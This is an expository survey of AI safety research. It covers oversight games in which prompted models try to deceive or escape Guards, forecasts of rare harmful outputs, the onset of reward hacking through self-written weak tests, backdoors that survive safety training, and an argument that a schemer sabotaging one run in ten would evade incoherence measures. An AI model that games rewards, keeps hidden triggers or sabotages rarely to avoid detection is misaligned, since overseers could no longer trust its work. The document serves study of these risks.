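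The adversaries were also ordinary models prompted to deceive or escape, because the researchers could not retrain the many proprietary ones. Developers train such models to be honest and cooperative, which may make them worse at playing this role. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused so often that the researchers left it out of Wargames. If stronger models have had more of this training, the Houdini slopes may underestimate how quickly deception would improve in models that deceive without being prompted to.

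Engels and colleagues hope that the same method, applied to realistic settings, could eventually estimate the probability that a powerful AI escapes human control. They also show that if each round of oversight fails with probability f, and one failure is permanent, the chance of keeping control halves every (log ½)/(log (1 − f)) rounds. That is 69 rounds when f is 1 percent, and just over one round for the oversight chain that succeeds 58 percent of the time.

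The standards they cite for aircraft and reactors are much stricter than anything in these games. With equal slopes and a gap of 400, a failure rate of one in 10,000 would require a head start of about 2,000 points in one step, or 1,920 in two. Nesting hardly helps here, so nearly all the safety would have to come from a game that overwhelmingly favors the Guard. The researchers likewise recommend designing oversight tasks in which Guards start ahead and gain more from general ability.

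### Newer evidence on judges

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication or refit of the Elo curves. Most follow-up work addresses narrower questions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, for instance, tests whether a weak judge labels a stronger model's answers more accurately after a debate than after hearing one adviser or seeing the answer alone.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about the curves. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, and people or weaker models judged the answers. About half the people started with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while hearing a single adviser did not improve it.

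Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent accuracy, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though that drop could be chance (p = 0.068). The two models started at almost the same accuracy and moved in opposite directions, while people, who started far lower, gained the most. This is hard to reconcile with a single curve that predicts a judge's performance from general ability. It isn't a direct test, because the study measured changes in accuracy, not Elo ratings, and people had much more room to improve. Carro and colleagues, too, relied on leaderboards to establish that the debater was more capable than the judges, a measure they describe as limited.

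People have weaknesses of their own as the first overseer in a chain. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, asked participants to check an AI system's answers by researching them online. Afterwards the participants were more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong. The study tested only simple protocols, and the researchers call for checking whether oversight keeps working as problems get harder and models more capable. For human overseers, that would mean measuring the slope that Engels and colleagues estimated only for machines.

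## Forecasting rare failures and the onset of reward hacking

Most safety tests, including those of human overseers, cover hundreds or thousands of cases, while a popular chatbot answers billions of requests, so a model that passes its tests may still fail once enough people use it. Similarly, a model that has been learning to solve problems may turn to reward hacking partway through training, earning high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Both warnings leave out how many requests or training steps it takes for the problem to appear.

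### Elicitation probabilities

Counting failures works poorly when they are rare. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how often behaviors occur under realistic prompts, has this limitation. To avoid this problem, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures the elicitation probability of a query, which is the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. This probability varies even when no failure occurs. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a query that a model refuses once may get a harmful answer on another attempt.

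Many queries have a small probability of eliciting a harmful answer, which a single attempt would probably miss. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. When the model always chose its most likely next word, 1.6 percent of the requests got a harmful answer. When they sampled 10,000 random answers to each request, 74 percent of the requests got at least one harmful answer.

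A made-up example shows why the highest elicitation probabilities matter most. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸, one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴, and the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in rarity. The last column assumes one answer per query.

| Number of queries, n | Elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds | Chance of at least one failure in n queries |
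|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00000001 | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 6% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.32 | 99.7% |

An evaluator who tries 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly see no failure, but a deployment with a million queries should produce about six. About 99 percent of the expected failures come from the riskiest 0.1 percent of queries, and an evaluation set of 1,000 contains about one such query.

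Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, which the middle column approximates. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure, shown in the last column. Behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. Here, one query in 100,000 exceeds 0.1.

### A straight line from extreme-value theory

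The forecast first converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

This stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. A probability of 10⁻⁴ becomes −2.22, for example, and 0.1 becomes −0.83. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, the method assumes that, among the highest scores,

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. The score that one query in n exceeds is then −(log n + b)/a. (Their paper gives this formula with the sign of b reversed.) In the example, a is about −3.32 and b about −14.28. For n = 100,000, log n is 11.51, so the forecast score is −0.83, which converts back to an elicitation probability of 0.1.

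The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. By its central theorem, if the distribution of the maximum of many independent draws, suitably shifted and rescaled, approaches a fixed shape as the number of draws grows, that shape must be one of three types. For the Gumbel type, the chance that the maximum exceeds x is 1 − e^(−ε), where ε = e^(−(x − μ)/β), and μ and β set the distribution's location and spread. When x is large, ε is tiny and the chance is almost exactly ε, so its logarithm is nearly a straight line in x. The maximum of m draws exceeds a very high x about m times as often as a single draw does, so the line for single queries has the same slope.

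Jones and colleagues argue that elicitation scores are of the Gumbel type by analogy with scaling laws for pretraining, in which a model's loss falls as a power law in compute, but the theorem doesn't establish this. The Gumbel type also doesn't guarantee a straight line over a long distance. Normally distributed scores belong to it, but their tail curves. A line drawn through the scores exceeded by one draw in 100 and one in 1,000 predicts a score of 4.62 standard deviations for one in 100,000, when the true value is 4.26. For one in a billion, it predicts 7.67 instead of 6.00. These forecasts are too high, which is the cautious direction, but a tail heavier than exponential would make them too low.

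The forecast is also sensitive to a few measurements. If the one-in-1,000 elicitation probability in the example were 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for one in 100,000 would fall from 0.1 to about 0.011.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main tests used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each. Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one specific harmful sentence as the elicitation probability, because a model can calculate it in a single pass. For two Claude models and their base versions, they fitted the line to evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

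The line's forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 orders (a factor of about 250) for a normal distribution fitted to all the scores. The line's forecasts were within one order of magnitude 72 percent of the time. If the average and the 72 percent figure cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28 percent must have missed by more than three orders on average. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and the line's were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the normal distribution.

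Behavior frequency was easier to forecast, with an average error of about 0.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of six. For aggregate risk, extrapolating from 1,000 queries to as many as 500,000 gave an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

The probability of one specific sentence does not cover the other harmful answers a model could give. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 0.5.

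They also tested whether different system prompts, the instructions developers give a model, would make it choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecasts had an average error of 0.05 in probability, compared with 0.12 for forecasts using the normal distribution. But when no evaluation prompt had made the model favor the misaligned answer, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the errors rose to 0.14 and 0.18.

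Checking a forecast requires measuring the outcome, so all these deployments were small enough to serve as evaluation sets. Forecasting from thousands of queries to billions would mean extrapolating well beyond the tested range.

### When the evaluation set misses a kind of query

Jones and colleagues assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and did not test a shift between the two. Even without a shift, a small sample can miss a rare kind of query. If one query in 20,000 uses a trick that works half the time, an evaluation set of 1,000 has only a 5 percent chance of including one, while a deployment of 100,000 should include about five. If the evaluation set includes none, the fitted line would describe only the other queries.

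*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) separates this error from two others, curvature in the tail and random variation in the top scores. On average, the random variation makes a line fitted to ten points too steep, so its forecasts tend to be too high. This may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too high more often than too low.

Real prompts gave the opposite result. Schwarzer and Niekum used prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen for its large error, a line fitted to 250 prompts gave a forecast 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for 2,050 others, only about eight times as many. In a separate experiment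 on password leaks, the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83 when they drew the evaluation prompts only from the mildest kind of attack.

Small changes in wording can also change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues found this by having a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the target model. They measured the chances with importance sampling, which meant sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweighting the results. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, each occurrence counts as a thousandth. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting and replaced Jones and colleagues' hand-picked sentences.

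With these estimates, 30 percent of the rewordings predicted the worst-case risk in the other 70 percent well. The test was mild because the random split put rewordings of nearly every original request in both parts, and because the forecast covered only 2.3 times as many queries as the evaluation.

### Simulating when reward hacking takes over

During reinforcement learning, the chance of a bad answer changes as the model trains. The gold-reward curves from earlier sections describe the resulting loss of quality as a function of distance from the starting model, but a developer planning a run may want to know at which training step hacking becomes widespread. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks, and tries to predict it from the training recipe, which consists of the initial model,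 the order of the training problems and settings such as the learning rate.

The data come from 325 training runs on programming problems, covering 33 recipes and more than 19.3 million answers. In most runs, a model could cheat by writing its own weak test function and getting full reward for passing it. In the rest, it could cheat by writing code that worked only for the examples shown in the problem.

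SimHack does not simulate the model's parameters. For each problem, it tracks the probabilities that an answer is correct, a hack or something else.

1. Deng and colleagues estimate the starting probabilities by sampling many answers from the untrained target model.
2. At each simulated step, the program takes the problems that the recipe schedules and randomly draws the planned number of answers to each.
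3. It compares each answer's reward with those of the other answers to the same problem, as the real training algorithm does.
4. It uses these comparisons to update the probabilities for every problem, because learning to hack one problem can encourage hacking on others.

They estimate the strength of these effects from real runs. Repeating the simulation gives a distribution of onset times, which is more useful than a single number because onset times also vary between real runs of the same recipe.

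The third step makes problem difficulty matter. Suppose one of 16 answers is a hack and all the others fail. The hack's reward is then 3.9 standard deviations above the group's average. If eight honest answers also succeed, it is only 0.9 standard deviations above, so training reinforces the hack much less. This fits a result on problem order, in which putting easy problems first led to earlier hacking than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest this happened because the hard problems then come together at the end, where hacks compete with few correct answers.

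Reward hacking also began earlier with larger samples. If each answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a hack, a step with 256 answers has a 23 percent chance of including at least one, and a step with 1,024 answers has a 64 percent chance.

How often a model hacked before training was not enough to predict the onset of reward hacking. Deng and colleagues cite Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) as evidence that this initial rate is informative. But in their own runs, a model with a higher initial rate sometimes took much longer to reach the onset, and the same initial model reached it at very different times under different training recipes.

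### SimHack against five real runs

For the main test, Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of one recipe on a 0.6-billion-parameter model. They then predicted the onset of reward hacking for eight recipes on a 4-billion-parameter model and ran each recipe ten times. For comparison, they used five of the ten runs to predict the other five, averaging over 100 random splits.

| Measure | SimHack | Five real runs |
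|---|---|---|
| Relative error in the median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Loss for the 20th percentile of onset times | 0.079 | 0.083 |
| Rank correlation between predicted and real onsets | 0.85 | 0.67 |

The simulator predicts a recipe's results better than five real runs do because it can average over 100 simulated runs. The real runs have no systematic error, but their median varies a lot. More real runs would reduce that variation.

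The averages also include one recipe for which both methods had zero error, probably because none of its runs reached the onset and all were assigned the last training step instead. Without that recipe, the average errors are about 13 and 27 percent. The advantage nearly disappears for the 20th percentile, the time by which hacking has begun in a fifth of runs, which is more useful to a cautious developer.

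The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with about 49 for one run of the larger model. The 133 hours exclude the initial sampling, which required about a million answers (1,024 for each of 992 problems), roughly 20 times as many as an average run of the larger model generates. A developer therefore saves the most compute by comparing many recipes that start from the same model.

Deng and colleagues used the simulator's predictions in this way to choose four hand-designed problem orders before training real models on them. On average, reward hacking began 96.6 percent later than with four standard orders, and before it began, the models' rate of correct answers without hacking was 4.7 percent higher in relative terms. The follow-up didn't include any designs the simulator had ranked poorly, so it doesn't show how much of the delay came from the simulator's choices and how much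 from the researchers' designs.

### An indicator that rises before hacking

A developer can also look for warning signs during a run. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) propose one called PRIME in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. At intervals, they showed the model a fixed set of programs that passed these tests but failed a complete set. They asked it whether each program solved the task, whether the incomplete tests would accept it, and how the program exploited those tests. Two other language models graded the replies, and the indicator is the share of programs for which all three replies scored at least 4 out of 5.

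The indicator passed 0.35 near step 124. Sustained hacking, defined as a hack rate of at least 25 percent in two consecutive checks, began near step 164. Beigi and colleagues call the 0.35 threshold descriptive, so the lead of about 40 steps was not an advance prediction. The indicator also crossed nearby thresholds before hacking began, but the length of the warning depends on which threshold a developer picks. Hacking began within about 20 steps after the indicator reached 0.55 and more than 60 steps after it reached 0.15.

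There is better evidence that the indicator adds information beyond the current hack rate. Among model versions with a hack rate below 5 percent, the rate 20 steps later was 5 percent for those with a low indicator and 37 percent for those with a high one. Beigi and colleagues also found related signals in the model's internal activations a few steps before they appeared in its replies. Removing those signals reduced the hack rate by 26 percentage points but also increased ordinary failures.

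The indicator measures whether a model can recognize an exploit, not whether it will use one. When Beigi and colleagues switched a hacking model to the complete tests, its hack rate fell from 40 to 6 percent within 20 steps and later to 3 percent, while the indicator stayed near 0.73. After they restored the flawed tests, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The high reading was therefore misleading about the model's current behavior, but it correctly indicated that the model would hack again if the loopholes returned.

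EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, uses importance sampling to estimate the probability of exploits while they are still rare. Early in training, its estimates are too low by orders of magnitude.

Any such lead time also depends on how researchers define the onset. Beigi and colleagues use a hack rate of 25 percent, while SimHack uses 50 percent. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies 12 pairs of thresholds, chosen beforehand, for the gap between proxy and clean reward and the frequency of the shortcut. It then uses the onset step that results from most of the pairs. The onset varied considerably with the flaw, as models exploited biases toward a certain tone or vocabulary early and a bias toward self-praise later.

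### What would fail first after a change

The straight-line forecast has the strongest theoretical support and needs only two coefficients, but it would be the most vulnerable to a change in users. The first assumption to fail would be that the evaluation set contains the riskiest kinds of query. The fit would not reveal this failure, because the top ten evaluation scores could still lie on a perfect line. New tasks cause the same problem. A new training recipe changes all the model's elicitation probabilities, but a developer can measure them again and refit the line.

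No limit theorem supports SimHack, and it needs at least eight coefficients for each problem. It couldn't make predictions for new tasks, because a problem that is missing from the reference runs has no coefficients. It worked well across changes in model size, problem order, number of answers and learning rate. However, a different training algorithm could change how rewards affect behavior, and Deng and colleagues say the update rule would then need adapting. New users would affect the predictions only if their requests became training problems.

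A new training recipe would first undermine PRIME's assumption that a given reading leaves about 40 steps before hacking. When Beigi and colleagues closed two of the three loopholes for a model that was already hacking, its recognition of the remaining exploit rose only 12 to 17 steps before its use of that exploit did. New tasks would need a new set of example hacks, which could not include exploits that nobody had discovered. The set would also miss any new exploits that users found after release.

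## Estimating how alignment effort and incoherence change with model size

Developers usually replace a model with a more capable one, so they want to know whether alignment gets harder as models grow. Published findings are mixed. Larger language models agree more with users' stated opinions, and backdoors (hidden behaviors that a particular input triggers) survived safety training best in the largest models. But models trained with RLHF became harder to trick into giving harmful answers as they grew, and within model families ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters, resistance to jailbreaks showed no relation to size.

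Studies also disagree about the alignment tax, the capability a model loses through alignment training. InstructGPT did worse on some standard language tests after RLHF, though mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the training greatly reduced the decline. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF lowered the scores of models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters but raised those of models with 13 and 52 billion.

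*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), a single-author preprint, treats such findings as measurements of different quantities and proposes a separate scaling exponent for each risk.

### An exponent for each risk

Canale defines the alignment burden as the amount of some resource that a given training method needs to bring a model from a given starting state to a fixed safety target. The assumed functional form is

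B = aN^α

where N is the model's size and a and α are coefficients for one risk. If α is 0.5, a model with 100 times as many parameters needs 10 times the effort.

The resource could be the number of failures to correct, the training effort needed to reach the target, or the capability lost in reaching it, which is the alignment tax at a fixed level of safety. A power law with a positive a can't represent cases where reaching the target improves capability, so Canale recommends a model that allows the tax to be negative. All the measurements so far use training effort.

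Canale says that scaling helps if α is below 1, that alignment keeps pace with size if α is around 1, and that alignment accumulates debt if α is above 1. This threshold assumes that the alignment budget grows in proportion to N. If the budget grows as N^β, the threshold is β. For example, if a developer trains larger models on proportionally more text, pretraining compute grows as N², so the threshold is 2 if alignment gets a fixed share of that compute. If alignment instead depends on a fixed-size team of experts, the threshold is 0. An α of 0.6 would therefore mean that scaling helps in the first case but that alignment accumulates debt in the second.

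The preprint also contains a toy model in which each correction permanently uses up some of the AI model's capacity. In one scenario, the exponents are 0.6 for jailbreaks, 1 for sycophancy and 1.15 for reward hacking, while deception has an exponent of 1.3 and is never detected. If the AI model doubles in size each round, it runs out of capacity for corrections in round 22, because the exponent for reward hacking is above 1. Canale chose these numbers to illustrate the idea and did not measure them or test whether corrections use up capacity in this way.

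### Why a sum of power laws bends upward

The total burden of several risks is a sum of power laws. When both axes are logarithmic, a single power law is a straight line, but a sum of power laws with different exponents is a curve that gets steeper.

1. The slope of log B against log N is the average of the risks' exponents, each weighted by that risk's share of the total burden.
2. As N grows, risks with above-average exponents take up a larger share of the total, which raises the average.
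3. The slope increases at a rate equal to the weighted variance of the exponents. A variance is never negative, so the slope can only stay the same or rise.

Suppose one risk makes up 90 percent of a small model's burden and has an exponent of 0.4, while another makes up 10 percent and has an exponent of 1.2. The last column shows a power law fitted to the first three sizes.

| Relative size | First risk | Second risk | Total | Slope | Fitted total |
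|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.48 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 3.8 | 0.73 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 5.7 | 25 | 31 | 1.05 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 14 | 398 | 412 | 1.17 | 151 |
| 10,000 | 36 | 6,310 | 6,345 | 1.20 | 839 |

A researcher with these three models would conclude that scaling helps, because the fitted exponent is 0.74. But at 10,000 times the starting size, the true burden is more than seven times the prediction, and its exponent is close to 1.2. The slope of 1.05 at the largest measured size would have been a better warning than the fitted exponent.

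This result holds only if the burdens add and the exponents stay constant. If a risk's burden levels off or disappears in large models, a fit on small ones can overestimate instead. Canale also found that corrections overlap. Training Qwen2.5 models to avoid false answers reduced the rate of risky stated dispositions by an average of 16 percentage points, so correcting both problems together probably takes less effort than the sum of correcting each separately.

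### How tightly each size must be measured

For m model sizes spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, the 95 percent interval around a fitted exponent extends in each direction by

t × σ / √S, where S = (R ln 10)² × m(m + 1) / (12(m − 1))

Here σ is the typical scatter of the logarithm of the burden around the line, R is the number of powers of ten that the sizes cover, and t comes from Student's distribution with m − 2 degrees of freedom.

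With five model sizes spanning two powers of ten, the interval for the exponent is ±0.87σ. Estimating the exponent to within ±0.1 therefore requires σ to be at most 0.11, which means measuring the burden at each size to within about 11 percent. With seven sizes over the same range, 16 percent is enough, and with eight sizes over 2.2 powers of ten, 19 percent is enough.

Canale classifies a risk as keeping pace only if its whole interval lies between 0.9 and 1.1. An interval of ±0.1 meets this condition only when the estimate is exactly 1, and all of Canale's intervals are wider than that. His studies could therefore have shown that scaling helps or that debt accumulates, but not that alignment keeps pace.

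### The preregistered results

Canale published his analysis plans before examining any outcomes, so he could not choose a method based on the result it gave. But he estimated the exponents from the data rather than predicting them in advance.

Canale reanalyzed data that Howe and colleagues had released on eight Pythia classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. In the main task, the models detected spam while an algorithm searched for text that would fool them. Howe and colleagues repeatedly attacked each model and retrained it on the attacks. Canale measured the compute needed to reduce the attack's success rate to 10 percent or less without lowering ordinary accuracy by more than 2 points. This compute grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters, with a 95 percent interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. As a share of pretraining compute, it fell from about 0.3 percent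 for the smallest model to 0.03 percent for the largest.

However, the training recipe changed with model size. The smallest model had 60 rounds of attack and retraining and the largest had 5, which may have overstated the effort the small models needed and made the exponent too low. The four smallest models shared a recipe, but their exponent of 0.25 has a wide interval, from −0.37 to 0.87. When Howe and colleagues trained on a weaker attack, no model reached the target against the stronger one, so they could not estimate an exponent. The exponent therefore depends on the training method as well as the risk.

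For the other study, Canale trained Qwen2.5 models himself, using the same recipe at every size. For three of the risks, he used seven base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and questions with two possible answers. He froze each model's weights and trained a small add-on to learn the correction. He measured the burden as the number of training examples needed to reach the target without losing more than 2 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. He then converted examples to compute. Because the compute per example is proportional to N, the exponent for compute is the exponent for examples plus 1.

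For the fourth risk, he planted a backdoor in five models with up to 14 billion parameters, then tried to remove it both with and without knowing its trigger. The table's intervals are wider than ordinary 95 percent intervals because each study tested several exponents at once.

| Risk | Exponent in compute | Interval | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on Pythia spam classifiers | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | Scaling helps |
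| False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Scaling helps |
| Risky stated dispositions | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Scaling helps |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger known | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger unknown | Not estimable | | Undetermined |

Alignment can require more compute as models grow even when the classification is "scaling helps". With an exponent of 0.48, going from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters requires about 11 times as much compute but only a thirteenth as many examples. Examples may be the scarcer resource if people must write or check every one.

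The result for false answers depends heavily on the choice of target. Before any correction, the smallest model gave false answers 53 percent of the time and the largest 12 percent. The target was 10 percent for both, so the largest model needed almost no correction. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's starting rate, the exponent rose to 0.57, with an interval of 0.10 to 1.00, and the risk became undetermined. The same change barely affected the exponent for risky dispositions, because the starting rates were similar at every size.

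The slopes also rose with size, as they would for a sum of power laws. For risky dispositions, an exploratory fit estimated a slope of 0.99 at 72 billion parameters, with an interval of 0.63 to 1.33. So the advantage Canale measured comes mostly from the smaller models and may be gone at the largest size. In a preregistered replication on five Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, both risks again met the rule for "scaling helps". But the result for dispositions depended on the smallest model, which lost too much general knowledge during correction to meet the target. Without that model, the exponent was 0.85, with an interval of 0.52 to 1.20.

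The sycophancy result depended heavily on one run. In the only planned run at 72 billion parameters, the model met the target only after the largest amount of training. Two runs that Canale added later needed only 128 to 256 examples, about the same as the next two smaller models. Including them lowered the exponent to 0.83, but it is still undetermined.

### What the exponent leaves out

A model's behavior before correction and the effort needed to correct it can change in opposite directions. As the Qwen2.5 models grew, the share of answers that matched the user's stated view rose from 61 to 96 percent, yet the largest model needed no more examples than the smallest in its two later runs. The larger models were clearly more sycophantic, but these results don't clearly show that their sycophancy was harder to remove. Canale's framework separates these two questions, which is an improvement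 on treating alignment as a single property.

The backdoor is closer to what worries people about very capable models. When Canale knew the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the behavior at every model size. When he didn't, it survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models. Removing a known failure can therefore take little training even when the effort needed to find it is unknown, and the burden doesn't include that effort. The backdoor was in a frozen add-on that the safety training could counteract but not edit, which may partly explain why it persisted.

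The fitted exponent still clearly describes how the effort needed for a known correction grows relative to a chosen budget. It doesn't cover failures that developers don't know about, which were also part of the original dispute. Canale makes no claim about current frontier models.

### Bias, variance and incoherence

Developers also disagree about what kind of failure to expect from more capable models. One longstanding worry is that an AI system will competently pursue the wrong goal. In a 2023 blog post, the researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed instead that more intelligent systems behave less coherently and tend to fail by being a "hot mess". His evidence was a survey in which people ranked animals, humans, organizations and AI models by intelligence and coherence.

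Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure this by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

The researchers gave a model the same task repeatedly, at least 30 times in most experiments, and compared the results with a known correct one. Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and variance is how much the individual results differ from the average. They define incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if the model makes the same error every time and approaches 1 if its errors cancel out on average.

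For software tasks, they recorded which tests each attempt passed. If an agent passes a test with probability p, and a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average squared error is 1 − p. The average result is p, so the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Incoherence is the variance divided by the error, so for a single test it equals p, the pass rate.

Incoherence depends on how an agent's failures are spread across tests. An agent that always fails the same 10 tests out of 100 and always passes the others has an incoherence of 0. An agent that fails each test 10 percent of the time has the same error rate but an incoherence of 0.9. The measure shows whether failures recur on the same tests, but not whether they serve a purpose.

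### Trends with task length and model size

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in mid-2025. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software problems from SWE-bench, and questions about AI safety. The most consistent result was that incoherence rose as models used more words to reason or took more actions.

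Harder questions lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with above-median length were more incoherent than shorter ones, although accuracy was similar. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that this pattern could come from the questions rather than the models, because for many questions a short argument can plausibly support only a few of the answers, while a long one can support more. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in most cases, so length alone is unlikely to be the cause.

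The researchers grouped general-knowledge questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. Larger models were less incoherent on easy questions. On the hardest group, incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, but the trend was noisy.

To explain such trends, they fitted separate power laws to bias and variance. Total error is then the sum of two power laws, and whichever part falls more slowly eventually makes up most of the error. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.08 and a variance of 0.02, for an incoherence of 20 percent. If every tenfold increase in size divides the squared bias by 10 and halves the variance, a model 100 times larger has a squared bias of 0.0008 and a variance of 0.005. Its incoherence is 86 percent even though its variance has fallen by three quarters, so a rise in incoherence doesn't mean that a model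 has become more erratic.

A synthetic experiment showed the same pattern. The researchers trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. They then let each network continue from its own predictions. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers thought this suggests that networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably. But all the training examples came from an algorithm with the right objective, so the experiment can't show how often training instills a wrong one.

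### Does variance rule out a wrong goal?

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that this definition of incoherence has little to do with the ordinary meaning of the word. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost completely incoherent by this definition but could still be extremely capable. He also argues that most of the experiments showed incoherence staying level or falling with size, and that a small network's bias in the synthetic test reflects a lack of ability rather than a wrong goal.

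A co-author of the paper replied that "coherence" had been a confusing term and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The team revised the paper and its blog post. The revised post calls the relationship between intelligence and incoherence inconsistent, and notes that the method needs well-defined targets, which limits what it can measure about hidden objectives.

Sohl-Dickstein, a coauthor of the paper, defended its main argument in the comments on RobertM's post. He wrote that developers try to reduce a model's total error but make no real effort to control how that error divides into bias and variance, so the division is worth measuring. He considers the model in RobertM's example safer than one with the opposite proportions, because any wrong goal it pursued would probably change between runs. He also expects measured trends to predict the errors of superintelligent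 systems better than thought experiments do, since scaling laws for loss have often extrapolated well from small systems.

Sohl-Dickstein answered the objection that the paper ignores deceptive models by arguing that a schemer would consistently produce a particular unwanted outcome, which counts as bias. That is true of a model that schemes in every run, but an agent that deliberately sabotages one run in ten, and otherwise passes a test, has an incoherence of 0.9, the same as an agent that makes an innocent mistake one time in ten. A schemer that wants to avoid detection would presumably act rarely, so the measure would be least informative about the models that cause the most concern.

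The study also did not cover consistency within a single run, as acknowledged in the first reply. A model could adopt a different wrong goal each time it starts and pursue it competently for thousands of steps. Its errors would vary from run to run, so it would count as incoherent, even though in every run it would coherently pursue a wrong goal, which is the behavior the original dispute was about. Hägele and colleagues also say that their tasks had no serious flaws in the training objective. If the objective is wrong, they expect the resulting bias to dominate as models become more capable, because training reduces the other errors but not that one.

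## Errors in fitting and extrapolating a scaling law

Sohl-Dickstein trusts measured trends because of capability scaling laws, which predict a language model's loss (its average error in predicting the next word) from its size and the amount of text it trains on. Researchers have far more data for these laws than for any alignment law, so errors that persist in capability laws are likely to be worse in alignment laws.

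Papers often support a fitted curve with its R², the share of variance it explains. An R² of 0.99 means that the squared distances between the points and the curve add up to 1 percent of what they would be for a flat line at the average. A high R² is easy to get when a quantity rises or falls steadily, because almost any curve with the right direction fits better than a flat line. R² also depends only on the points used to calculate it. In Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues' *Skaling* (2026), two versions of one law had R² values of 0.995 and 0.996 on the same data, but the second version's error on the most distant test points was nearly four times as large.

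### Two curves that separate outside the data

Suppose a developer tests five models, the largest 100 times the size of the smallest, and the percentage of unsafe answers follows 2 + 8x^(−0.3), where x is the size relative to the smallest model. The rate levels off at 2 percent as models grow, but the developer doesn't know this and fits a power law without a floor, which gives about 9.7x^(−0.20).

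| Relative size | Actual rate (%) | Fitted power law (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 9.7 |
| 3.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| 32 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 10,000 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.1 | 0.6 |

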